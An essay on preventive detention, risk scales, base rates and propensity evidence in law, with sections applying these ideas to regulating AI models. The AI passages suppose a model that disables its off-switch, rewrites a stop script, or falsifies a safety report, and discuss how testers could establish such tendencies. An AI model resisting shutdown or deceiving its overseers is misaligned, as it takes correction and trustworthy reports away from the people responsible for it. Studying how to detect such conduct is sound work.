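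A judge can detain a defendant before trial without finding a mental disorder. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court upheld a federal law that allows judges to hold defendants when no bail conditions would keep others safe. The Court noted that the law applies only to serious charges and that the prosecution must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, at a hearing where the defendant has a lawyer and can cross-examine witnesses. The judge must also give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately. Speedy trial law limits how long the detention can last, and in *Foucha* the Court pointed to that limit when it refused to let Louisiana rely on *Salerno*. Where detention has no fixed end, as in Kansas, periodic review has to limit it instead. Kansas examines each detainee every year, and detainees can petition a court for release.

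### Germany and the European Court of Human Rights

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the only grounds on which a state may detain someone. The European Court of Human Rights has held that one of these grounds allows detention to prevent a specific, concrete offence, but not a general policy of detaining people for a "continuing propensity to crime". A state that wants to detain a dangerous person for longer must therefore rely on another ground, normally a criminal conviction or "unsound mind".

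In 1986 a German court convicted a man known as M. of attempted murder and robbery and ordered preventive detention after his prison term. The law then capped such detention at ten years. In 1998 Germany abolished the cap, including for people already detained, and M. stayed in detention after his ten years ended in 2001. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that the extra years no longer followed from his conviction. It also found that Germany had punished him retroactively. German law did not class the detention as a penalty, but the court did, because M. was held in an ordinary prison under conditions much like those of other prisoners.

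Germany's Constitutional Court responded in 2011 by striking down the whole system and requiring preventive detention to differ clearly from prison. Detainees now get better living conditions, individual therapy and a judicial review at least once a year. The European Court found these changes sufficient in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018). Ilnseher had murdered a woman when he was 19. After he served his ten-year sentence, the German courts ordered his preventive detention because of a sexual disorder. The European Court accepted that, once he was in a purpose-built centre that offered him treatment, he was detained as a person of unsound mind and the detention was no longer a penalty.

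American and European judges agree that detention for dangerousness need not be punishment, but the Europeans give more weight to the conditions of detention. In *Hendricks*, the majority held that the detention was not punishment even though Kansas had barely begun to provide treatment.

### England's indefinite sentences

England tried a simpler scheme. Imprisonment for public protection (IPP) was available from 2005 for offenders whom a judge considered dangerous but whose crimes did not merit a life sentence. The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, which was sometimes shorter than two years. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that he was safe to release. At first, judges had to presume an adult was dangerous if he had an earlier conviction for any of more than 150 offences, unless the presumption would be unreasonable.

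The number of IPP prisoners who had never been released grew from 24 in June 2005 to 6,078 in June 2012, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). Prisons could not provide enough of the courses that these prisoners needed to show they had changed. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court held that keeping men in prison past their tariffs without access to such courses was arbitrary. Parliament abolished the sentence for anyone convicted after 3 December 2012, but did not release or resentence the people already serving it.

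On 30 June 2026, 856 IPP prisoners had never been released and another 1,415 were back in prison after a recall (Ministry of Justice, *Offender management statistics quarterly*, 2026). Of those never released who had passed their tariff, about eight in ten were at least ten years past it. By 30 September, the number never released had fallen to 832. The recalls do not prove the original predictions right, because a person can be recalled for breaching release conditions without committing a crime. Mahmood (2024), then justice secretary, announced that she would bring in measures to help released IPP offenders move on from their sentences.

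Ministers long refused to go further. In September 2025 the government's position was that the Parole Board must find each prisoner safe before he could leave (Hansard, *IPP Sentences*, 2025). In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence during the current parliament. His office's reason was that some IPP prisoners have served their terms many times over, while people recently convicted of serious crimes could get out early (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes*, 2026). David Blunkett, who introduced the sentence as home secretary, has called it the biggest regret of his time in government, the Law Gazette reported. The Justice Gap's *‘Twenty years of damage’* (2026) puts the number of suicides among IPP prisoners at 96, and noted in September that the government had not said what would happen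 to individual prisoners.

Periodic review did not prevent any of this. At each review, a prisoner had to show that he was safe, which is hard to do from prison. Good behaviour in prison proves little, and bad behaviour counts against him even if the sentence itself has made him desperate. No one had to check whether the sentence had been a mistake. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal freed Niki Haycock, who had received an IPP sentence in 2006 for offences that did not qualify for one. According to *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026), he spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he could have expected under a correct sentence.

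### How good the predictions are

*Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) may be the low point in courts' handling of predictions. Thomas Barefoot had murdered a police officer in Texas, where a jury could impose a death sentence only if it found that he would probably commit more violent crimes. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would. They answered hypothetical questions about a man with his history, and one put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association filed a brief against this kind of testimony. Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior* quotes the brief's main claim, that long-term predictions of dangerousness are wrong in at least two out of three cases, even under the best conditions.

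The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the testimony anyway. It reasoned that a ruling against psychiatrists would cast doubt on predictions that courts and officials routinely make, and that the defence could always attack the evidence before the jury. It also noted that the Association had not claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". Texas executed Barefoot the following year. Perlin, Harmon and Geiger (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, call the ruling the Court's most heavily criticised criminal procedure decision of modern times. The Court's first reason is the weaker one, because relying on such forecasts elsewhere doesn't make them accurate. The practices it had in mind, such as bail and parole, also mostly leave room to correct a mistake.

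The Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* later followed up 155 Texas prisoners whom expert witnesses had called dangerous at capital trials. Only 5 percent went on to commit a serious assault, and 20 percent had no disciplinary record. These figures don't establish a 95 percent error rate, because most of the men were under close guard and had little chance to hurt anyone. The foreword, by the defence lawyer David Bruck, gives an example from outside prison. Gerald Mason murdered two California police officers, then lived for nearly 46 years as an apparently law-abiding citizen before the police caught him.

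Doctors' predictions of dangerousness usually go untested, because doctors don't release the people they consider too dangerous. The Supreme Court created an exception in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), when it held that New York could not keep a prisoner in a secure hospital after his sentence without the hearing that other psychiatric patients received. The state had to move 967 patients from its hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary ones, and many of them later went home. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years and found that about 20 percent were violent towards someone and about 3 percent behaved badly enough to go back to a secure hospital. After a similar ruling in Pennsylvania, roughly 14 percent were violent within four years.

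These were natural experiments, since a court rather than a doctor chose who got out, but they are imperfect tests of psychiatric judgement. Many of the New York patients were middle-aged or older after long confinement, and the state had often kept them out of habit, without recently assessing each one. The studies show that the hospitals were holding several harmless people for every violent one, but they are weaker evidence of how accurately a careful doctor could predict whether a new patient would be violent.

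Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner tested clinicians' predictions of violence in a 1993 study in *JAMA*. They took 357 patients from a psychiatric emergency department whom staff expected to be violent, and matched each with a patient who had raised no such concern. Over the next six months, 53 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the comparison group were violent. So the clinicians had some skill, but their predictions for women were no better than chance.

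Actuarial scales replace the clinician's overall impression with a fixed list of facts and a score for each. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which Canadian researchers developed in the early 1990s from the records of 618 men at a maximum-security hospital, uses 12 items, including age at the time of the offence, trouble at primary school and a score for psychopathy. Researchers usually report a scale's accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offended had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect scale gives 1. The Guide's AUC was about 0.75 on its original sample. Scales generally do somewhat better than unaided clinical judgement, and two assessors are more likely to agree when they use one. But most items on the older scales are facts about a prisoner's past that he cannot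 change. If his score can hardly fall, a yearly review based on it is unlikely to change the decision to detain him.

The best-known summary of this research is a meta-analysis that Seena Fazel and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2012. They pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people in 13 countries, followed for about four years on average. Of the people whom violence scales rated as moderate or high risk, 41 percent went on to commit violence, compared with 9 percent of those rated low risk. The scales flagged about nine in ten of the people who became violent, but also nearly two thirds of those who did not. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the scales were useful for identifying people who could safely be released, but should not be the sole basis for detaining anyone.

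A further decade of research has not changed these findings much. In 2022, Fazel's group reviewed 36 studies of scales used in sentencing and found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the larger independent studies. Small studies, and those co-written by the scale's developers, tended to report better results. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the scales for people leaving secure hospitals because it was still uncertain how well they predict violence, although staff there use them routinely.

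### Why a decent test flags mostly harmless people

Part of the problem is arithmetic, and it would remain even if the tests were much better. The base rate is the share of a population that has the property a test looks for. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 will commit a violent offence, a base rate of 5 percent, and that a test correctly classifies 80 percent of those who will offend and 80 percent of those who won't. It flags 40 of the 50 who will offend. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 950, which is 190 people. Of the 230 people it flags, only 40, or about 17 percent, will offend.

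The same test gives very different results in other populations.

| Will offend, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged who would offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

One practical reason to require a past act is that limiting the test to people with a record of violence raises the base rate, so a smaller share of those it flags are harmless. A low base rate also explains how a scale can sound accurate in a journal and do badly in use. At a base rate of 5 percent, a test would have to be right about 95 percent of the time for even half of the people it flags to be dangerous. To reach the 91 percent that Blackstone's ratio implies, it would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time, which is far more accurate than any violence scale.

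A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Running another 80 percent test on the 230 flagged people would leave 32 who would offend and 38 who would not, raising the share who would offend from 17 to 46 percent. But if both tests rely on the same police file, they will tend to be wrong about the same people.

### The objection on behalf of the falsely flagged

If a state detains all 230, it locks up 190 people who would have hurt nobody. They lose years for the sake of others, and none of them can prove that he is one of the 190, because detention removes the chance to show it. The officials who made the mistake can't see it either. If they release a man who goes on to kill, newspapers will report it, but no comparable story appears when they detain a man who would have harmed no one. Officials therefore have a constant incentive to detain too many people.

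The test may have correctly identified a disposition to violence in some of the 190, even though it wrongly predicted what they would do. A man can have a strong disposition of this kind and never encounter the conditions that would trigger it. That is little comfort to him, because he was held to prevent harm he would not have done. But it means a court cannot tell from a count of later offences whether the test detected a tendency.

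Defenders of preventive detention often compare it to quarantine, which isolates people who may carry a dangerous infection even though they are blameless and many would infect nobody. In 1979 the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued that anyone who accepts quarantine will find it hard to object in principle to detaining dangerous people. The usual answer is that an infection spreads whatever the carrier decides, whereas a dangerous person does harm only if he chooses to, and the state should treat him as able to choose otherwise. *Crane* can be read as a response, since it restricts confinement to people whose capacity to choose is seriously impaired. Quarantine also differs from preventive detention because it typically lasts weeks and a laboratory test can end it.

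Another reply is that the state may restrict people for the general benefit if it compensates them for the disadvantage. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society must do this when it restrains people for the risk they pose. Germany's comfortable detention centres provide a little of this compensation. But it is hard to know what payment would make up for twenty years of detention, and governments seem reluctant to try. In 1981 an English committee under Jean Floud proposed a different justification. It argued that everyone is normally entitled to be presumed harmless, but that someone who has already done serious violence has forfeited this presumption, so the state may fairly shift some of the risk of error from his possible victims to him. This argument fits *Hendricks* rather well. It would not justify detaining anyone who has done nothing, and it fits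 poorly with the detention of IPP prisoners whose crimes had earned them short tariffs.

Courts mostly answer this objection by pointing to review. Where review works, it does weaken the objection, because a mistaken detention that lasts three months is much less bad than one that lasts for life. But review only helps if the detained person has a realistic way to pass it, and the English experience suggests that a legal right to a hearing doesn't guarantee this.

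### Delaying a model on a prediction

Most of what makes this objection serious applies only to people. A model kept in storage for another round of tests does not lose time with its family or face stigma afterwards, and a regulator does not insult it by predicting what it will do. Even if models have interests that count morally, a delay would probably be among the milder things that anyone could do to them.

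Delaying a safe model still harms its developer, who loses income, and the users who would have benefited. The law treats losses of this kind as much easier to justify than the loss of liberty. Medicines regulators keep new drugs off the market until their makers have tested them, and do not compensate the makers of drugs that turn out to be safe. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one, the reverse of Blackstone's ratio, the threshold for delaying a model falls to about a 9 percent chance of danger. A test result that left a 17 percent chance would then be enough to delay a model, though it could never justify locking a person up for years.

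That argument is strong for short delays and weakens as they lengthen. If a model that helps doctors find tumours is delayed, some patients' health will suffer. If a careful developer waits while a careless one releases its model, the delay may even increase the danger. And if five out of six delays turn out to be unnecessary, developers will press for a weaker test and governments may well give in. Regulators also usually wouldn't have a figure like 17 percent. It came from a base rate, and there are too few frontier models to say with any confidence what share of them have a given tendency.

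Some of the legal safeguards therefore carry over, though for different reasons. *Crane*'s requirement of poor self-control does not seem to, because it exists to leave people whom punishment can deter to the criminal courts, and the threat of prison cannot deter a model. *Salerno*'s time limit is worth copying. A regulator could hold a model back for a fixed period and have to justify any extension with new evidence. It should also announce beforehand which results would end the delay. Otherwise the developer, like Foucha, has to prove that something will never happen. *M. v. Germany* suggests judging a measure by its effect as well as its name. If a "temporary" suspension continues after the developer has fixed the problem, it has become a penalty, and the regulator must justify it as one.

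An actuarial scale places a man in a group of similar men and predicts his behaviour from the group's record, so he can fairly complain that the state is judging him by what other people did. Testers can avoid this problem with an AI model by comparing that model's own behaviour with a stated limit. The complaint would apply only if a regulator restricted a new model because its predecessor behaved badly.

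### When one model runs in millions of copies

Assessments of a person's dangerousness usually concern whether that person will commit serious violence at all. A man with a one-in-a-million chance of serious violence on any given day would have to live for about 2,700 years, on average, before he committed any, and no court would call him dangerous. A model with the same chance of doing something equally serious in each session would do it about five times a day if it ran five million sessions a day. The probability that it does so at least once on a given day is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance per session and *N* is the number of sessions that day. In this example, the probability is more than 99 percent.

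At that scale, predicting that the model will misbehave at some point is almost useless, because it is almost always true. A regulator has to set a limit on how often the model may misbehave, given how bad each incident is. A false alarm is then a model that would have misbehaved at a rate below the limit, rather than one that would never have misbehaved.

Copies of a model also fail together. In the group of 1,000 people, the test missed 10 who went on to offend, at different times and for different reasons. If a test misses a bad tendency in a model, every copy of that version has it, and a single event, such as a date or a change to a widely used tool, could trigger it in many at once. A mistaken withdrawal also affects more people than a mistaken detention, because all the model's users lose the service on the same day. This is a reason to test before release, when fewer people depend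 on the model and a false alarm does less harm.

One benefit of this sharing is that an incident in one copy of a model is evidence about every copy running under the same conditions. By contrast, when one of the 967 Baxstrom patients attacked someone, New York learned very little about the other 966. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can also restrict every copy the same day.

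## How courts let a tendency be proved

A court that detains someone as dangerous has to decide what he is inclined to do, whereas an ordinary trial decides whether he did a particular thing, and his inclinations are at most evidence of that. Common-law courts have long distrusted such evidence. If a prosecutor tells jurors that a man charged with burglary has burgled before, she invites them to reason that he is the kind of person who burgles houses and therefore probably burgled this one. Evidence of the other burglaries, used in this way, is called tendency evidence, though American lawyers usually call it character or propensity evidence. Judges let juries hear it only under certain conditions, which amount to a theory of how many incidents, and of what kind, it takes to establish a disposition.

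### The American ban on character reasoning

Rule 404 in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) bars lawyers in federal courts from using a person's character, or his other crimes, to show that he acted in character on the occasion in question. The drafting committee thought such evidence relevant, but it quoted the California Law Revision Commission's view that character evidence has slight value, distracts jurors from what happened, and lets them reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the other evidence shows. A defendant may offer evidence of his own good character, because someone whose liberty is at stake may need a counterweight to the state's resources, but the prosecutor may then offer character evidence in reply.

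Prosecutors may use the same acts for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge, identity or the absence of a mistake. Suppose a nurse claims she gave a patient a fatal overdose by accident. If two of her earlier patients died of the same overdose, an accident is harder to believe, and a prosecutor can argue this without claiming that she is disposed to kill. The distinction is thin, since jurors who hear about the earlier deaths will probably draw that forbidden conclusion too. Since 2020, prosecutors have had to state the permitted purpose and their reasoning in writing before trial.

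Congress made a large exception in 1994. Under Rules 413 to 415, a court may admit evidence of a defendant's other sexual assaults or acts of child molestation for any relevant purpose, including to show propensity. Congress wrote these rules itself, bypassing the usual rule-making process, as Federal Evidence Review notes. The main argument for admitting such evidence is that prosecutors need it. Hamer (2019) points out in *The Significant Probative Value of Tendency Evidence*, a paper on Australian law, that in child sex cases the prosecution may have little besides the complainant's word. The point applies equally in America, but needing the evidence doesn't make it more reliable.

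Another limit on the ban on character reasoning matters more for AI. The ban applies only when character is used as a step towards proving an act. If someone lends his car to an incompetent driver and the victim of a crash sues the lender, the driver's incompetence is part of the claim, and Rule 405 lets the victim prove it with specific examples of bad driving. A red line based on propensity would resemble this claim, because a tribunal would have to find that a model tends to disable its off-switch, but not that it did so on a particular occasion. One of the courts' worries, that people infer an act too quickly from a tendency, would therefore not arise. The tribunal would still have to decide whether the incidents prove a tendency at all. The worry about inferring acts would return if someone used a model's test record to argue that the model, rather than a hacker, had wiped a company's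 logs.

### Why courts trust habits more

Rule 406 admits evidence of a person's habit, or an organisation's routine practice, to prove what they did on a particular occasion. The drafting committee borrowed its definition from McCormick's treatise on evidence, which describes a habit as a regular response to a repeated specific situation. Examples are going down a particular stairway two steps at a time and giving a hand signal before a left turn. Carefulness is a character trait rather than a habit, because it covers many situations, from business dealings to crossing the road.

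A habit is a disposition that specifies both a trigger and the behaviour it triggers. If a woman always signals before turning left, and an accident happened as she turned left, then the trigger was present and she very probably signalled. If her friends can only testify that she is careful, the jury has to guess whether she is careful enough to signal at an empty junction.

Psychological research supports the distinction. The Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed the research in 1985 and found that general traits such as honesty predict behaviour poorly, while a person's behaviour in similar situations predicts it better. Judges discussed these findings in the High Court of Australia's *Hughes v The Queen* (2017). Justice Gageler, dissenting, added that most people overrate personality and underrate the situation when they explain what others do. Jurors may therefore give tendency evidence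 too much weight even when they use it as the law intends.

The American committee declined to say how many instances make a habit. It named "adequacy of sampling and uniformity of response" as the key factors but thought it impossible to set precise standards for either. Courts generally don't let lawyers prove that a driver was drunk by showing that he often drinks. In *Levin v. United States* (1964), the court refused to treat a defendant's religious observance as a habit showing that he was at home on the Sabbath and not stealing, because observance depends too much on choice. But a California court let a jury hear that a dead man had flown planes from a factory to his employer on four other occasions, as evidence that he was the pilot and not a passenger when a fifth plane crashed.

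Proving that someone acts uniformly also requires knowing how often they had the chance to act that way and didn't. A driver who has run forty red lights may have stopped at ten thousand others, so a list of the forty can't show whether he usually runs them. Prosecutors rarely know how often a defendant passed up a chance to offend. People who collect reports of AI incidents have the same problem, but a tester who runs a model a thousand times knows how many of those runs had no incident.

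### The English rules

English law was once close to the American position. In *Makin v Attorney General for New South Wales* (1894), a couple was accused of murdering a baby they had taken in for a fee. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for the British colonies, held that prosecutors could not argue simply that the Makins were the sort of people who would do it. It nevertheless allowed evidence that they had taken in other babies and that police had found infants' bodies in the gardens of houses where they had lived.

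The Criminal Justice Act 2003 ended the ban. Section 101 lists seven "gateways" through which a jury may hear about a defendant's bad character. One admits evidence that is relevant to an important matter in issue. Under section 103, such matters include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged, unless having that propensity would make his guilt no more likely. Prosecutors may prove the propensity with earlier convictions for the same kind of offence, unless this would be unjust because the convictions are old or for some other reason.

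In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal reduced these sections to three questions, which judges still use. They ask whether the defendant's history establishes a propensity to commit offences of this kind, whether that propensity makes it more likely that he committed this one, and whether it would be unjust or unfair to rely on the convictions. Nicky Hanson had stolen about £600 from a bedroom at a pub. His record included burglary, handling stolen goods and aggravated vehicle taking, which the legislation puts in a single "theft" category. The court held that the burglaries showed a relevant propensity but that the handling and vehicle offences, without more detail, did not. Judges have to look at what a person did, since a single legal category may cover very different behaviour.

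*Hanson* sets no minimum number of past events. One conviction for shoplifting will not normally show a propensity to steal, but a single conviction may be enough if the behaviour was unusual, as with setting fires. This is reasonable in that setting fire to a building even once distinguishes the defendant from nearly everyone else, but it is weaker evidence that he would do it often. The court also warned prosecutors against using a bad record to strengthen a weak case.

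In *R v Mitchell* (2016), the UK Supreme Court settled how firmly a prosecutor must prove a propensity. Angeline Mitchell stabbed her former partner to death in Belfast and said she had acted in self-defence. Prosecutors offered evidence of seven other episodes, most involving threats or attacks with knives, to show she had a propensity to use knives against people. None had led to a conviction. The trial judge told the jurors only that this evidence "may or may not help you".

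The Supreme Court held that jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the propensity exists before they rely on it. They should consider the incidents together and need not be sure of every one. Suppose jurors think each of three accounts is 80 percent likely to be true, so that none would be enough alone. If the accounts are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.2 cubed, or less than 1 percent. If the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. When there is only one incident, as in an earlier case about a man who had attacked people with a broken glass in another pub, jurors must be sure of it because they have no other evidence of the propensity.

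*Mitchell* also held that propensity is at most an incidental issue and cannot establish guilt alone, according to the UKSC Blog's summary. Judges also worry about trials within trials. In *R v O'Dowd* (2009), the prosecution introduced three old rape allegations against one defendant, and the trial took six and a half months. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions.

Strict proof gives courts a reason to deny that they are dealing with propensity. In *R v Kawa and Davies* (2023), prosecutors in a stabbing case showed that the defendants had carried knives before, and the judge did not give the direction that *Mitchell* requires. The Court of Appeal decided that the direction was unnecessary because the evidence concerned who had brought the knife, not anyone's propensity. *Bad Character Evidence* (2023), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, calls this most unsatisfactory. The criticism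 seems right, because a man's past knife-carrying helps to show that he brought this knife only if it shows that he tends to carry one.

### How specific a tendency must be

Australian courts ask whether tendency evidence has "significant probative value", meaning that it would make a disputed fact significantly more or less likely. In *Hughes*, a television actor charged with 11 sexual offences against five girls argued that the acts were too different to support a common tendency. The High Court rejected this argument by four votes to three, according to the University of Melbourne's *Hughes v The Queen*. The majority thought the evidence supported a fairly specific tendency to take advantage of girls opportunistically despite a high risk of being noticed. Without that evidence, jurors might have disbelieved each girl because the conduct she described was so brazen.

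The majority separated how strongly the evidence supports the tendency from how strongly the tendency supports the charge. A tendency that is easy to prove often does little to prove the charge. Almost any misconduct helps to prove that a man is "dishonest", but his dishonesty is weak evidence that he committed a particular fraud. In an example Gageler repeated from another judge, a tendency to steal cars is weak evidence that a man stole a certain black Porsche, but a tendency to steal black European sports cars and set them on fire is strong evidence if the Porsche was stolen and burnt.

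The next year, in *McPhillamy v The Queen* (2018), the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial because the jury had heard tendency evidence that should have been excluded. A former assistant housemaster was charged with abusing an altar boy in a cathedral's public toilets in the mid-1990s. Two men testified that he had abused them at a boarding school ten years earlier, and the defence did not challenge them. But nothing except the disputed charges suggested that he had offended in between, and homesick boarders who came to his bedroom were in a different position from an altar boy he allegedly followed into a toilet. The evidence showed only that he was the kind of person who might have done it. New South Wales has since changed its legislation so that courts presume such evidence to be significant in child sexual abuse cases, which makes a result like this less likely there.

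The trade-off in *Hughes* also applies to AI. A benchmark that combines flattery, white lies and sabotage could prove beyond doubt that a model is "deceptive" but still give a regulator almost no idea whether the model would falsify a safety report.

### Entrapment as a test of disposition

In American federal law, the entrapment defence depends on what the defendant was already inclined to do, whereas most defences concern what he did or what he was thinking. If officials induced him to commit a crime, the prosecution must prove that he was predisposed to commit it.

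The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson ordered two magazines with nude photographs of boys from a bookshop when federal law allowed it. Congress then made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post. Two government agencies found his name on the shop's mailing list and wrote to him over 26 months through five invented organisations and a fake pen pal. Some letters presented buying such material as part of a fight against censorship. He eventually placed an illegal order, and a jury convicted him.

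The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jacobson was predisposed before the investigation began and independently of the agents' approaches. His bookshop order could not prove this because it was legal when he made it, and the agents might have caused his later behaviour. The majority wrote that officials may not "implant in an innocent person's mind the disposition" to commit a crime. This is the reverse fink problem, in which a test creates the disposition it appears to find. Entrapment is usually a question for the jury, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases* explains, but here the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict.

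Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that the government had offered Jacobson two chances to buy illegal material and he had taken both. She would have measured his predisposition just before agents first suggested the crime, rather than before they first contacted him. This would help investigators, who often have to talk to someone before they can learn anything about him. But in this case it would have let the government count inclinations that its own letters may have encouraged.

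The rival test of entrapment depends on what the officials did, not on the defendant's disposition. According to the legal website Chan Robles, the defence is available if their methods created a substantial risk that the person tempted would commit the crime. The Model Penal Code includes a version of this test, and several Supreme Court justices have argued for it in separate opinions. English judges also focus on police conduct. Since *R v Looseley* (2001), they have mainly asked whether officers did more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to break the law, and they can halt the prosecution if so.

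Each test has an awkward result. Under the rival test, a hardened dealer may go free because an officer pushed too hard. Under the predisposition test, prosecutors can use a man's record against him, which brings back much of what Rule 404 keeps out. But learning about a disposition requires knowing how other people would have responded to the same inducement, and courts consider this only under the rival test.

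### Ten acts, all provoked

Suppose prosecutors accuse a pharmacist of selling strong painkillers to a stranger without a prescription, and he denies it. They have video of him making ten similar sales, all to one undercover officer. Each time, she wept, said she was in agony and offered triple the price.

The ten sales are nearly identical and undisputed, and a prosecutor might call them a habit, but they show only a tendency to give in to a weeping customer with a lot of money. Under *Hanson* or *Hughes*, they are strong evidence of that narrow tendency and weak evidence that he sold to the stranger, unless the stranger also wept and overpaid. If prosecutors charged him with the ten sales themselves, *Jacobson* would require proof that he was disposed to sell before the officer walked in. Immediate agreement to the first sale would be some evidence of that, but the tenth sale would add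 very little.

The number of incidents may matter little, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a pharmacist inclined to sell illegally would give in to this officer 90 percent of the time, and that the officer is so persuasive that an ordinary pharmacist would do so 80 percent of the time. Each sale is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as likely if the pharmacist has the inclination, and all ten sales together are 1.125^10, or about 3.2, times as likely. Suppose instead that a customer simply asks, and that the inclined pharmacist would sell half the time and the ordinary one 5 percent of the time. A single sale to this customer is ten times as likely if the pharmacist has the inclination, so it is better evidence than all ten of the officer's purchases. Even 3.2 is probably too high, because it treats the purchases as independent, and a man who has broken the rule once for a customer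 may find it easier to do so again.

The officer could improve the evidence by going back and asking plainly, but the pharmacist would remember her. A tester doesn't have this problem with an AI model, because she can give a fresh copy the same request without the pressure. She can also give the request with the pressure to other models to see how many comply.

Provoked behaviour matters more for a model than for the pharmacist, however. Entrapment law exists partly because the state should not manufacture crimes and then punish them. A tester who provokes a model punishes nobody, and hostile users may later apply the same pressure as the tester. A tendency to give in is therefore dangerous, but the finding should specify the pressure. A finding that a model disables its off-switch when a user insists for an hour that lives depend on it may be a good reason to restrict the model, but it is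 not evidence that the model does so unprompted.

### What gives tendency evidence weight

The Australian Law Reform Commission proposed a list of factors for judges to consider, including how similar and how unusual the acts were, how often the person had done them, and how long ago. Parliament left the list out of the statute, but judges weigh much the same factors. *Mitchell* gives a reason to add whether the incidents were independent, and *Jacobson* gives a reason to add whether the person was induced to act.

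| Factor | Why it adds weight | What a laboratory test of a model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Chance becomes a poor explanation | Thousands of runs, including a count of those in which nothing happened |
| Similarity | People behave more consistently in similar situations | Exact control of the test conditions, but an uncertain match with ordinary use |
| Unusualness | A rare act distinguishes one person from others | A comparison with other models on the same test |
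| Independence | Separate sources are less likely to share a mistake | Little, if every run uses one team's scenario and grading method |
| Absence of inducement | The investigator did not produce the behaviour | Versions of the test with less pressure, but no act that happened without a test |

How unusual a tendency is matters less for a red line than for a trial. A court uses unusualness to connect an act to one person among many, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model disables its off-switch too often has the same concern even if every other model does so too. The age of the evidence is also less of a problem than it was in *McPhillamy*, because a model's parameters stay the same until its developer changes them. After an update, though, the old results are evidence about the earlier version.

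Independent evidence is harder to get, because repeated runs share any flaw in the scenario or the grading software. Tests by a second laboratory with its own scenarios and graders would probably strengthen the evidence more than another thousand runs by the first.

Laboratory evidence is weakest on inducement, because the tester chooses the situation, the tools and the wording. She can remove the pressure step by step, and if the model still rewrites the stop script after a neutral instruction, that is fairly strong evidence of a tendency. But evidence of what a model does outside tests has to come from records of ordinary use, which the developer usually holds if the model runs on its servers.

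## Answering for a dangerous animal, employee or product

A man whom a court finds dangerous bears the consequences himself. A dog cannot pay damages, so the victim of a bite sues its keeper, the person legally responsible for it. Victims can also sue an employer for hiring a violent man, or a manufacturer for selling a badly designed machine. Rules about AI will have to work similarly as long as models have no money or legal standing. Liability then depends largely on what the keeper must have known about the tendency, and on whether he had a duty to find out.

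### Tigers and horses

English judges used to sort animals by species. Under the old rule, as *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) describes it, the keeper of a wild animal such as a lion was strictly liable, meaning that he had to pay for the harm it did however careful he had been. The law conclusively presumed that he knew it was dangerous. The keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if that animal had a vicious tendency and he actually knew about it. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a zoo's camel crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. Experts testified that camels are domestic animals all over the world, and the zoo did not know that this one had ever bitten anyone, so the visitor lost.

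The Animals Act 1971 kept the division but redefined it. A dangerous species is now one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and whose adults are likely to do severe damage. Lord Nicholls gave the tiger as an example in the House of Lords case *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). The keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable even if he took every precaution and did not know it was dangerous, unless he has one of a few defences, such as that the victim accepted the risk.

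For horses, dogs and other species outside that category, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable only if the victim proves three things:

1. The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. This was due to characteristics that are not normal for the species, or are not normal for it "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
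3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

Some cases are easy because the animal's trait is not normal for its species. One dog habitually attacked people carrying handbags, and one horse panicked at farm machinery. The words about particular circumstances are harder to apply, because an ordinary animal may be dangerous at times.

### The horses that bolted

One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. It was one of three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley. Something had terrified the horses, and they had pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then fled about a mile to the main road. The trial judge rejected the claim that the Henleys had fenced the field carelessly, so Mirvahedy could win only under section 2(2).

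The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that bolting counted as a dangerous characteristic even though any horse might have done the same. Nobody disputed that the damage was likely to be severe or that the Henleys knew how frightened horses behave. Horses do not normally bolt, but they do when they are frightened enough, and the majority thought the words about particular circumstances covered this. Lord Scott, dissenting, would have limited strict liability to abnormal characteristics known to the keeper and left other cases to the law of negligence.

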